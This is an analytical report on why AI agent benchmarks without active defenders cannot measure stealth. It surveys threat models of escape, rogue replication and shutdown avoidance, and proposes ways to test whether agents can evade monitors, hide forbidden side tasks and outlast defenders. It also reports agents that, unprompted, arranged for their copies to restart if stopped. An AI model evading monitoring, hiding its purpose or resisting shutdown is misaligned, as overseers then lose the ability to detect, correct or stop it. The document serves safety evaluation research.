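# AI agent benchmarks without active defenders, and the unmeasured skill of evading detection

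## How agents are tested, and what an active defender would change

AI agent benchmarks are standardised tests of how well an AI system carries out multi-step work on a computer. Four of the best known are SWE-bench (fixing bugs in open-source software), WebArena (tasks on mock websites), OSWorld (tasks on a desktop computer) and Cybench (computer-security exercises). Developers use the scores to track progress, and researchers and governments also use them to judge how dangerous a model might be. One danger under discussion is that an AI system could escape its operator's control, copy itself elsewhere and keep running. People would presumably notice eventually and try to stop it.

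Most benchmarks contain no active defender, meaning a person, program or AI system that watches the environment during a run and can block the agent, evict it or shut it down. The test environment is a static target. Apart from the direct effects of the agent's actions, it does not change in response to what the agent does.

An agent consists of a language model and a harness, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The harness is ordinary software that connects the model to tools such as a command line, a web browser, or a mouse and keyboard. The model reads a task and writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. A score therefore measures the model and harness together, and a better harness can raise it without any change to the model.

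### The course of a benchmark run

A task is a single test with fixed inputs and a fixed criterion of success, and each attempt at it is a trial. Each trial begins with a reset, in which the test software rebuilds the same files, accounts and programs so that nothing remains from earlier attempts. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, previous trials had left version history behind, and Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through it.

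The agent then uses its tools until it declares the task finished or reaches a limit on time, steps or text. A grader, often a short program, checks the final state of the environment. If the task was to book a flight, the grader looks for the reservation in the database and ignores any claim by the agent that it booked the flight. A model's output varies between trials, so testers usually repeat the task and report a success rate.

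Outcome scoring grades only the final state. Anthropic's guide recommends it for most purposes because agents often find valid routes that the designers did not foresee, and a grader that required one sequence of steps would mark those down. This is sensible for ordinary office work, but it means that two trials ending with the same file in the same folder get the same mark, even if one filled the system's logs with refused requests and the other left a single line. The transcript, the full record of the trial, still shows the difference. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues for reading transcripts because the way an agent works can carry information about its future performance that the final score omits.

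Designers also have good reasons to keep the target static. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) give benchmark builders a checklist that includes clearing all leftover state before each task, freezing the whole environment on the day of release, and avoiding anything that keeps changing, such as a live website. A defender who reacts slightly differently each time is hard to reconcile with that advice. Two laboratories can compare scores on SWE-bench because both ran their agents against the same unresponsive target.

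### Five layers of defence

"Defended" can mean several things, and a hypothetical example helps distinguish them. A company assigns an agent to tidy the documents on one of its servers. The agent sets out to copy a payroll file from a second server, though it has no permission to open the file. The second server is badly configured and nobody is watching it. The agent tries forty routes that fail before finding one that works. A grader that checks only for the copy records a success.

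Hardening changes the target before the run begins. An administrator installs updates, deletes unused accounts and corrects file permissions, which removes most of the forty-one routes, so the agent may well fail. But if nobody is watching the hardened server, the agent can keep trying until its budget runs out, and its failed attempts don't make later ones any harder.

Automated blocking applies fixed rules during the run. The server might lock an account after five wrong passwords. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on each computer that records activity, raises alerts and can block actions automatically. It might halt the copying program. Mistakes can therefore set the agent back during the run. But because the rules don't change, they are one more fixed obstacle for the agent, and a patient agent might find out where the limits are.

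Monitoring lets a defender observe the agent but not intervene. A monitor (a program, model or person that reads an agent's actions and flags suspicious ones) notices the burst of refused requests and raises an alert, but the file still leaves the server. Besides success, the tester can now measure time to detection, which is the interval between the agent's first unauthorised action and the moment a defender notices it.

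With incident response, somebody acts on the alert. In a large company this is the job of the security operations centre, the team that investigates alerts and decides what to do, though an AI system can do part of the work. The responder disconnects the server, cancels the account's credentials or stops the agent's process, so the outcome depends on whether the agent finishes before it is contained. Suppose the agent needs ten minutes from its first unauthorised action to finish copying the file, and the alert reaches the team after four. If the response delay (the interval between detection and effective containment) is twenty minutes, containment comes at minute 24, after the copy is finished. If the delay is three minutes, containment comes at minute 7 and the copy is incomplete, even though the agent is just as skilled at breaking in. The agent's ability to change course once a route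 closes also starts to matter.

Defenders can also learn between attacks. After an attacker steals a file, the team closes the route the attacker used, writes an alert for the pattern it found in the logs and perhaps plants a decoy. The next attempt then faces a network that has changed. The benchmark removes this effect by resetting between attempts, which erases what the defenders learned along with any traces the agent left.

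An active defender both monitors a network and responds to attacks, so a test that only hardens the network, or monitors it without responding, does not include one. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, states that its simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and that the tests did not penalize an agent for actions that would have set off alerts. For future tests, the institute lists hardened networks, active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response as separate additions. The list does not include defenders who learn from one attack to the next.

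### Loss of control and self-sustaining operation

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert survey of the research, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, it says, AI systems would need the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives them the access and opportunity. Benchmark scores provide evidence only about capability. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly refers to "no clear path to regaining control".

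These definitions all assume an opponent. Regaining control can only prove costly or impossible if somebody would try to regain it, so a test in which nobody tries leaves out part of the definition. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition, under which loss of control occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. A system could meet that definition before anyone tried to stop it, so a test without defenders might capture it. The stricter definitions are the relevant ones for escape.

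Self-sustaining operation is narrower. It means that an AI system keeps itself running over time by obtaining computing power, money and access without its operator's consent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the related idea of persistence as continuing to operate despite attempts at shutdown, for instance by copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new hardware. Self-sustaining operation can occur without loss of control, and the reverse is also possible. An operator who discovers that a system has been secretly paying for its own server could still shut it down with one command, while a system that nobody can control may run out of money within days.

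### Construct validity

Whether a test score supports a conclusion about any of this depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability people take it to measure. The concept comes from psychological testing, where researchers needed ways to check tests of things they could not observe directly, such as personality. Its components include content validity (whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability), ecological validity (how closely the test resembles real settings), and predictive validity (whether the score forecasts later performance).

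For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the test measures the ability it claims to measure. The review stops at 2024 and covers all kinds of language-model tests, many of them simple question sets, so the percentages do not describe agent benchmarks in particular. It advises benchmark builders to define the ability they are testing and acknowledge which aspects of it the test leaves out, and this advice also applies to agent benchmarks.

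Zhu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of validity in agent benchmarks. A test has task validity when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target ability. It has outcome validity when a positive grade means the agent succeeded. They assessed ten widely used benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven and in outcome validity in seven. A dummy agent that returned empty responses scored 38% on the airline portion of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, because some requests were impossible and the grader counted an empty response to those requests as correct.

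With every such fault fixed, a benchmark with a static target would accurately measure the ability to complete tasks on static targets, but its score could still be misread as a measure of something else. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a score supports a claim about an ability only if the test keeps that ability necessary for success. The paper applies this rule to cheating, such as looking up published solutions, and reports paired comparisons in which such shortcuts inflated scores by 0.45 to 1.00. The rule also applies to stealth, which means reaching a goal without triggering a detection that leads to a response. The agent in the payroll example passes whether or not a defender would have detected it, so its success is direct evidence that it can break in, but not that it can do so stealthily.

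A model that is very good at breaking in may also be good at staying hidden, but checking this requires measuring stealth separately and comparing the two. Public benchmarks provide little data for that comparison. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight or self-replication. That count excludes any private testing by developers and government institutes. Studies that focus on loss of control provide slightly better evidence. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 of them, covering systems up to mid-2025, and none reached high external validity, meaning confidence that the findings hold outside the experiment. They add that responsible researchers may never be able to reach it for the most dangerous abilities.

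### Which inferences need a defender

The question, then, is which inferences from a benchmark score to an escape scenario require a defender in the test, and which do not.

Some conclusions plainly don't require a test with an active defender. If an agent repeatedly fails to copy the payroll file from an unwatched server, it will probably also fail when a team is defending that server, since a defender mostly takes options away. This holds only if the failure reflects the agent's ability. Anthropic warns that a success rate of zero over many trials usually points to a broken task, and too small a budget can also produce a zero. Even a genuine failure doesn't rule out success against a defender, because the agent might get the file by deceiving the defender. Success also carries over if the real target is as weak and unwatched as the test. The AI Security Institute concluded on this basis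 in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access. It declined to say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Other inferences require tests against an active defender. Successes against a static target, however many, cannot show how long an agent would go unnoticed, whether it could continue after losing its credentials, or whether it could avoid shutdown. Repeated trials can even mislead. An agent that succeeds in 75% of independent trials has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. The first figure applies to an escaping system that can fail undetected and needs only one success, and the second to an operation that must complete three such stages without failing. Neither applies if a failed attempt alerts a team that then closes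 the route, because the attempts are no longer independent.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tracked the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. They acknowledged that their test environments were mostly static, rarely penalized a single mistake and included no other autonomous agents. They scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", including whether the environment changes on its own and whether an opponent exploits errors. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate over time on messier and tidier tasks. This gives some reason to expect progress on tidy benchmarks to carry over to messier work, but it is weak evidence about work against active defenders because the tasks contained so little opposition.

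It is also risky to estimate a defender's effect from human experience. In the same study, the researchers scrambled the file names in a file-search task and made the instructions vaguer. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model, rose from 34% to 50%, apparently because the vaguer wording kept it from hunting for one misleading phrase. This is only one task, but it shows that an obstacle for people need not be one for an agent. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a direct comparison that runs each network scenario first without an AI defender and then with one, so that the difference in results can be attributed to the defender.

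## What SWE-bench, WebArena, OSWorld and Cybench leave out

SWE-bench, WebArena, OSWorld and Cybench test agents only without active defenders, which is half of a comparison between undefended and defended settings. Their designs show what each test records, what earns a point, and what happens to an agent that behaves suspiciously.

### How the four benchmarks work

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its 2,294 tasks from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) to 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each task comes from an accepted change that resolved a reported problem, edited the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass. The model receives the problem report and the code from before the fix, and it submits a patch, a file listing the lines to change. The grader applies the patch and runs the tests, including a median of 51 per task that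 check whether the patch broke anything else. The task counts as resolved if they all pass. In the original experiments, a search program picked out some files, and the model only read them and wrote its patch. Later coding agents can also open files and run commands first, but the grader still judges only the patch.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests agents on working copies of four kinds of website: a shop, a discussion forum, a site for sharing code, and the administration pages of an online store. Its 812 tasks, written from 241 templates, include finding information, such as when the user last bought shampoo, and making changes, such as deleting one person's reviews. The agent can click, type, scroll, switch tabs and go to an address, for at most 30 steps. The grader compares the agent's answer with a reference answer or, if the task was to make a change, runs a program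 that inspects the website's database or pages. The sites do enforce account permissions, and some tasks are impossible, so the agent should report that they can't be done. But nobody uses the forum's 661,781 accounts, so no one can read the agent's posts or report them to a moderator.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent a whole desktop computer, running in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the test software restores from a saved snapshot. Its 369 tasks come from tutorials, forums, video courses and earlier benchmarks, and 30 of them are deliberately impossible. The agent can do anything a person could do with a mouse and keyboard, and it can also wait, declare the task finished or declare it infeasible. The experiments allowed 15 steps per task. A script then checks the final state, such as the contents of a spreadsheet, and gives a score between 0 and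 1. A few tasks depend on live information, such as a researcher's current citation count, so a real website might block the agent, but that would not be part of the test.

Cybench is the only one of the four benchmarks in which the agent attacks something. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four competitions, in which the agent proves that it broke into a system by finding a hidden string called the flag. The agent works in a container (an isolated software environment) running Kali Linux, an operating system stocked with security tools. In many tasks it also attacks one or more servers in separate containers. It may run any command, up to 15 in the main experiments. It scores 1 if it submits the flag or if the flag appears in the output of one of its commands, and 0 otherwise. The fastest human teams took two minutes on the easiest task and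 almost 25 hours on the hardest.

Zhang and colleagues write each step of a run as an equation:

s(t), o(t) = Execute(s(t−1), a(t))

Here s is the state of the environment, a is the agent's action, and o is the output that the agent sees. WebArena and OSWorld use the same form, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. An active defender would add another input:

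s(t), o(t) = Execute(s(t−1), a(t), d(t))

where d(t) is the defender's move, chosen in light of whatever the defender has observed so far. A designer could also build a scripted defender into the Execute function, so the equation alone doesn't rule one out. But the environments in these papers don't include one.

The table compares what each benchmark does with an agent's conduct.

| Benchmark | Does the test record activity? | Does anyone read the record? | Can anything stop the agent for its conduct? | Does noise cost anything? | Does the environment remember earlier attempts? |
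|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Patch and test results | The grader runs the patch after submission | No | No | No, each task starts from a fixed snapshot of the code |
| WebArena | Actions and page states | The grader checks selected states; researchers study failures later | Only for repeated or invalid actions | It uses up steps | Changes last until the tester restarts the site |
| OSWorld | Actions and screenshots | Researchers study failures later | No, only the step limit ends a run early | It uses up steps | No, the virtual machine returns to a snapshot |
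| Cybench | Commands, output, time and text used | A program searches the output for the flag; researchers read logs later | No, only the limits on commands and text | It uses up commands, sometimes very few | No, the containers start from fixed images |

The benchmarks keep records, but nobody who could intervene reads them during the run. WebArena comes closest to responding to an agent's behavior. Its software halts a run if the agent repeats an action more than three times on an unchanged page or issues three invalid actions in a row. Zhou and colleagues added this rule to save time on runs that would probably fail anyway. An agent that tried a different forbidden page at every step would not trigger it.

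WebArena is also a partial exception on memory. Restarting a site takes up to a minute, and many tasks only involve looking up information, so testers don't need to reset after every task. An earlier agent's forum post could still be there when the next agent arrives, but nobody learns from the post or changes the site because of it.

### One break-in, two routes

Zhang and colleagues explain their task format with MOTP, short for "multiple one-time password". The target is a small website that asks for a username, a password and one-time codes. The agent's instructions name the server and list the site's files. The agent has a copy of those files, identical to the server's except that a dummy flag replaces the real one.

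A quiet agent might begin by reading the code for the login page, where it finds the username and password in plain text. It then reads the code that checks one-time passcodes and notices a faulty comparison that accepts the wrong kind of value as a match. It uses both discoveries in a single request, which the server's log would show as one successful login. The server returns the flag, the agent submits it, and the evaluator awards a score of 1.

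Suppose a second agent attacks the server before reading anything. It writes a short loop that tries 10,000 combinations of username and password, all of which fail, and then requests several hundred pages that don't exist. After that, it opens the files, finds the same two flaws and sends the same final request. The evaluator gives this agent a score of 1 as well, even though the server's log contains more than 10,000 failed requests before the successful one, enough to trigger an alert at almost any company that has automatic alerts.

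The limit of 15 commands barely restricts the second agent, because a single command can contain the entire loop. Cybench also tracks running time and the amount of text the model reads and writes, but these measure noise poorly, since a loop that sends 10,000 requests takes only a few lines to write. The one practical drawback of noise is that a flood of error messages might crowd out useful information, because the model could read only 6,000 tokens (fragments of words) at a time in these experiments.

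More detailed scoring doesn't separate the two agents either. To give partial credit, Zhang and colleagues divide MOTP into five questions: which file contains the login details, which file contains the flaw, which operator causes it, what type of value exploits it, and what the flag is. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-4o named the wrong file for the flaw but answered the other four questions correctly, including the flag. The questions test whether the agent understands the break-in, but none concerns what the server's owner would have noticed.

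In further experiments, Cybench gave agents three attempts at each task and kept the best result. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 12.5% with one attempt to 17.5%. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can solve a puzzle at all, but if the third attempt works, the score ignores two failures that could have alerted a defender.

MOTP is unusually easy to solve quietly because the agent can study the site's code without contacting the server. An intruder without the code must probe the target to learn about it, and each probe can leave a trace. If a model happens to solve MOTP quietly, that is therefore very weak evidence of how quiet it would be on an unfamiliar network.

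### A forum post and a bug fix

The same gap appears in ordinary office work that involves no hacking. One WebArena task asks the agent to post a question on the forum about whether a person needs a car in New York City. The grader checks that the latest post's address belongs to the forum's New York section and that its text contains the words "a car in NYC".

One agent could post the question directly in the right section of the forum. Another could first try several administration pages that its account can't open, then post the question in three wrong sections before posting it in the right one. Both pass because the grader checks the latest post. On a real forum, a moderator might have deleted the duplicates or suspended the account before the fourth post.

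WebArena defines its reward over the whole sequence of actions and states, not just the last one, so a designer could subtract a fraction of a point for every refused request without altering the websites. This would be a simple measure of how conspicuous an agent is. It wouldn't measure how an agent reacts to being caught, because the benchmark would still have no defender to catch it.

Every SWE-bench task comes from a pull request that a project maintainer accepted. The benchmark keeps the project's tests but leaves out the maintainer's review. The human solutions edit about 33 lines on average, but a patch that rewrites 3,000 lines gets the same score if the tests pass. So does a patch that fixes the bug and slips in an unrelated change that no test covers. A maintainer might have rejected such a patch, and might also have read that contributor's later patches more carefully.

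### Why the designers kept the targets static

Zhou and colleagues say they avoided live websites in WebArena because CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep programs out), unpredictable changes to content, and changes to a site's settings make fair comparison difficult. OSWorld gets similar control by using virtual machines, which Xie and colleagues can run in parallel and restore quickly, and in which an agent can make destructive mistakes without harming the host computer.

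Once automatic grading is built, each additional run also requires little beyond computing. Writing and checking the evaluation for OSWorld took about two hours per task, and the benchmark as a whole took roughly 1,800 hours. The original paper reports results for 26 combinations of model and input format. If each attempt at a task had lasted ten minutes and a person had watched every one, the watching would have taken about 1,600 hours, almost as long as building the benchmark. An AI monitor would be far cheaper than a person, but a low score might then be due to a good monitor rather than a weak agent.

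Leaving out a defender also makes Cybench's tasks easier to verify. Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for every task, and software reruns the scripts automatically to prove that each task is still solvable. If a defender could react, a script that succeeded once might fail the next time because the defender noticed it sooner, and the tester could no longer easily distinguish an impossible task from an unlucky attempt.

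None of these benchmarks was presented as a measure of stealth. SWE-bench tests bug fixing, which doesn't require stealth, and WebArena and OSWorld test whether an agent can carry out errands for a user who wants them done. It would be unfair to criticise them for lacking a security team.

This defence works less well for Cybench. Zhang and colleagues present it partly as a way to help policymakers understand cyber risk, and they say that well-chosen tasks can serve as "effective proxies for real-world hacking". They also caution that each exercise usually tests one skill, whereas real attacks may chain several flaws. The claim seems reasonable for finding and exploiting flaws, which is a large part of hacking. It's much weaker for breaking into a company that is watching for intruders, because the attacker must also avoid being detected.

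### When websites push back

Agents on the live web sometimes encounter defenses against bots. WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 real websites, was meant to exclude sites that show CAPTCHAs. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham et al., 2026) reports that this is now hard to guarantee because widely used sites such as Amazon sometimes show them. Studies also differ in how they count runs that hit such obstacles, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

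Akkil and colleagues revised the benchmark and used it to test Operator, a web agent from OpenAI. Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks, whereas OpenAI had reported 87% on the original version. Its success rate ranged from 100% on Apple's website to 35% on Booking.com. The revised version also changed the tasks and the marking, and the websites differ in many ways besides their anti-bot systems, so these gaps don't measure the effect of those systems. Akkil and colleagues recommend minimising the influence of CAPTCHAs and limits on how often a visitor can request pages, so that comparisons are fair. Even researchers who test on the live web therefore have good reason to treat these defences as interference.

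*Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) gives a more direct figure. It uses 80 tasks on websites behind commercial anti-bot systems and records only whether the agent gets access. The strongest existing product with complete published results got through in 309 of 400 runs, so the websites blocked about 23%. The blocking rate across the ordinary web is probably lower, because all of these sites had defences. However, most other published products presumably fared worse on the same sites.

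It is less clear how many websites have such defences. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) tested a tool for AI agents on 94 live websites. Of these, 61 had no significant bot detection, 24 had basic limits on request rates, and 9 used Cloudflare (a company that filters web traffic) or a similar service. The paper warns that its sample may favour permissive sites. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) cites an earlier survey in which 29% of the 50,000 most popular websites ran scripts that checked for automated browsers. But it points out that a website can run such a script without blocking anyone, so the 29% doesn't measure how many sites block bots.

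Results also depend heavily on the agent. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), a few web agents passed every defence tested. Agents advertised as stealthy did not necessarily do better than others and were sometimes easier to detect, so vendors' claims of stealth are weak evidence without testing.

Anti-bot systems, a form of automated blocking, are at least a real obstacle that the agent's developer didn't design. But they try to detect whether a visitor is a program, not whether the program is doing something it shouldn't, so an agent buying concert tickets for its owner may get the same treatment as one stealing customer records. An agent that passes has shown that it can look like a person with a browser. A yes-or-no record of access can't show whether a security team would notice what the agent did next.

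### The successors in 2026

By 2026 developers had replaced or revised several of these benchmarks, mostly because models had become too good at them or because the grading was faulty. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) explains that OpenAI and the SWE-bench team produced SWE-bench Verified to deal with vague problem descriptions and overly specific tests. In February 2026 OpenAI concluded that this version, too, had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Both faults concern the measurement of coding ability, and OpenAI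 would have had the same reasons to retire the benchmark if a maintainer had reviewed every patch.

Current models also do much better on OSWorld's original tasks than earlier ones did. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version, whereas the best model in the original paper managed 12.24% and the human participants about 72%. The replacement, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, is much harder. Its 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes for the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 again did best, but fully completed only 20.6% of them with 500 steps allowed.

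The new version also changes while the agent is working. For example, an email might arrive halfway through an expense claim and change what the agent has to submit. These emails are part of the task, not a penalty for suspicious conduct. A simulated user also answers the agent's questions. Separate safety reports audit how agents handled sensitive steps, which is an improvement on looking only at the final state, but the benchmark's description doesn't mention anyone who watches a run and can stop the agent. The benchmark also uses 31 self-hosted websites, partly to avoid anti-bot blocks.

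Even so, the results bear slightly on how agents might cope with a defender. Agents often missed information that arrived during a task, and they used less than 7% of their budget to find and fix their own mistakes. An agent that overlooks a new email might also fail to notice that someone has just cancelled its password. This is only suggestive, because a cancelled password produces an error message, which is harder to ignore than an email. The results also date from June 2026, before several stronger models came out.

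Other new benchmarks are also longer and more realistic. *SWE-bench Pro* requires larger changes across several files. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes Agents' Last Exam, which has more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional fields. Agents use real software in reproducible test environments, and graders compare the finished files with hidden reference files.

The most interesting successor in cybersecurity is FrontierCyber, from the AI security company Irregular. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* describes it as a test on real phones, databases, online services and networks, with their normal protections in place and no deliberately planted flaws. The targets are as well protected as real products, which is a considerable advance on most competition puzzles. However, the article doesn't mention an active defender, and every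 evaluation uses a fixed snapshot of the systems so that scores stay comparable.

FrontierCyber contains tripwires, such as marked files and database entries that an agent could see only by getting past a protection. Touching one earns partial credit, because it proves that the agent got somewhere it wasn't meant to reach. On a defended network, it would raise an alarm and might end the intrusion. Irregular could presumably reuse the tripwires to measure detection, by recording when an agent touched one and what a security team would have done.

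In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticise existing cybersecurity benchmarks for placing agents in clean, idealised environments before any attack has happened. Their own benchmark gives the AI agent security alerts and a frozen copy of the disk from a computer that an attacker has already broken into. The agent must work out what happened and plan the repairs. The attacker is no longer active, so it can't hide better or fight back.

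None of the 23 models tested on ten such computers completely detected and repaired the damage on any of them. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 72.4% across detection and planning. The models reliably found problems that the alerts pointed to, but struggled to find intrusions that had raised no alert. On average they detected 75.4% of the items related to the intrusion itself, but only 58.8% of the mechanisms an attacker had left behind to keep access. If AI systems take over more of this work, an intruder could gain a great deal by not setting off alerts, and Cybench scores don't measure that ability.

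## What escape and continued operation would require

How much an intruder gains by being quiet depends on what it has to do and how long that takes. Researchers try to work out both for escaping AI systems by writing threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a particular harm could come about. Threat models are weaker evidence than experiments because they are arguments about what would have to happen. They are also still sketchy, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a lack of detailed threat modelling as a key gap in the evidence on loss of control.

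### The steps in published threat models

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave an early definition of "autonomous replication and adaptation" in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). A system has this ability to the extent that it can make money (for example through freelance work or cybercrime), use the money to get more computing power, install itself on new machines, and improve itself. In 2024 METR developed the idea into a threat model of rogue replication, in which AI systems copy themselves outside human control.

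The 2023 definition doesn't require the system to escape, because METR wanted it to apply even if somebody had stolen or leaked the model's weights and the system was already out. None of its three conditions involves an opponent either, so a system could meet them all on an internet where no bank, cloud company or police force objected to what it was doing.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) compares METR's model with similar ones from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and groups the abilities they cover under acquiring resources, self-replication and self-improvement. Avoiding defenders comes in only indirectly, under self-replication, which includes getting the weights out of the developer's computers. The developer would presumably resist that.

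The loss-of-control chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explicitly includes opponents. It lists deception and "oversight evasion", meaning getting around monitoring or disabling it, among the relevant capabilities, and adds that a system would have to evade other people's attempts to regain control. The system would need to combine these abilities over long periods in real environments. The report concluded in February 2026 that current systems couldn't do this, since they lost track of long tasks and couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. Some of this evidence was already old, because the replication tests it shows used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

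METR was more concerned about roughly the same period. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored those models. METR asked whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. The companies could redact information or withdraw without a public announcement, so the assessment depends partly on what they chose to share.

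*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) gives the most explicit sequence of steps. It describes four levels of independence, each of which removes one way people could stop the agent. At level 1, the agent depends on a human sponsor for accounts and computing power, and anyone who stops the process or cancels the credentials shuts it down. At level 2, it earns enough to cover its costs but still runs in one place, so the hosting company can switch it off however much money it has. At level 3, it can start copies of itself elsewhere, and it persists if new copies appear faster than defenders take old ones down. At level 4, it also changes its strategies and code when platforms introduce countermeasures.

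An agent could run out of money before any defender stops it. Level 2 requires an agent's expected revenue to at least cover the cost of running the model, plus tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's claim that its model costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. They also cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that earned about $200 in one week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. That income would cover running such a model and leave about $30 for all other expenses. However, the two figures come from different systems, and both are self-reported. Qu and colleagues say there is limited evidence that agents can support themselves for long in realistic conditions, although they consider it a near-term possibility.

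It also matters who starts the process. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes a person who deliberately releases a self-copying AI program (an AI worm) from an agent that copies itself on its own initiative. The agent faces the extra barrier of having to smuggle out or recreate its own weights, and the most capable models may need a lot of specialised hardware. A person releasing a worm can choose a smaller model whose weights are already public. Needing more hardware probably also makes a large model easier to detect, because the owner of the machines may notice the unexplained use.

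### Four skills and how to test them

An agent would need a different skill at each stage of escaping and continuing to operate. Suppose it works inside the company that developed it, where a monitor reads its actions. To get its weights out, it has to do something forbidden while being monitored. It then breaks into another firm's server, where the security team doesn't know it exists. If the team finds it and cancels the account it is using, it needs another way to keep running. Eventually the server's owner, a cloud company and the developer may all be trying to switch it off.

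To test stealth, a tester could place the agent on a network with realistic alerts and a team that decides which alerts to act on. A run would count as stealthy only if the agent reached its goal before any response began. An agent is still stealthy if the team dismisses an alert as a false alarm, so counting alerts would underrate it. The tester also has to report how often the agent reaches its goal, because an agent that does nothing is never detected. Irregular, the company behind FrontierCyber, already treats evasion as a separate domain in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, alongside network attacks and finding software flaws.

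A defender who monitors an agent knows it is there and reads what it does, so the agent can hide only its purpose. To test how well it does this, a tester could give the agent a legitimate job and a forbidden side task, then count the runs in which it completes both without the monitor flagging it. The tester should also fix how often the monitor may flag honest runs, since a monitor that flags everything would catch every agent but be useless to a company. Models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If an agent ignores the side task because it suspects a test, the tester learns little about whether it could have evaded the monitor.

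An agent adapts to defenders if it reaches its goal after a defender has closed a route it was using. The tester could cancel the agent's password at a fixed point in every run and compare the success rate with that of uninterrupted runs. The interruption has to happen even if the agent goes undetected, because a stealthy agent might otherwise never face a defender. At least one other route has to stay open, or the agent can't succeed. A scripted interruption tests recovery from only one setback, so a person or AI system that keeps reacting to the agent's moves would be a harder and more realistic test.

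Avoiding shutdown means still running at the end of a set period despite attempts to stop the system. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a similar test in which an agent manages the computing load of a service while an automated process periodically scales the service down to reclaim resources. The researchers check whether the agent copies itself under this threat. But the process doesn't investigate the agent or learn from it, so the test resembles automated blocking more than incident response.

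Agents sometimes take steps to avoid shutdown without being told to. In two runs in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), an agent arranged for its copy to restart if somebody stopped it. The agent's general objective was to keep a copy running, but nobody had asked for this precaution and the scoring didn't reward it. The researchers removed these arrangements, and their experiments weren't designed to test long-term survival, so it is unknown whether the precaution would have worked against someone searching the machine. It might even have helped the defender, because a program that keeps restarting looks suspicious.

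### A race between the agent and the defender

A simple model shows when stealth matters most. Suppose a defender detects the agent at a constant rate of λ per hour, so the risk of detection in the next minute is the same however long the agent has been there. The chance that the agent goes unnoticed for t hours is exp(−λt), and the average time to detection is 1/λ hours. Containment takes another R hours after detection, and the agent needs T hours to finish its task.

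The agent finishes first if no detection occurs before hour T − R, because any later detection leads to containment only after the task is complete. When T is greater than R, this gives

P(agent finishes first) = exp(−λ(T − R))

When T is less than or equal to R, the agent always finishes, even if the defender notices it immediately.

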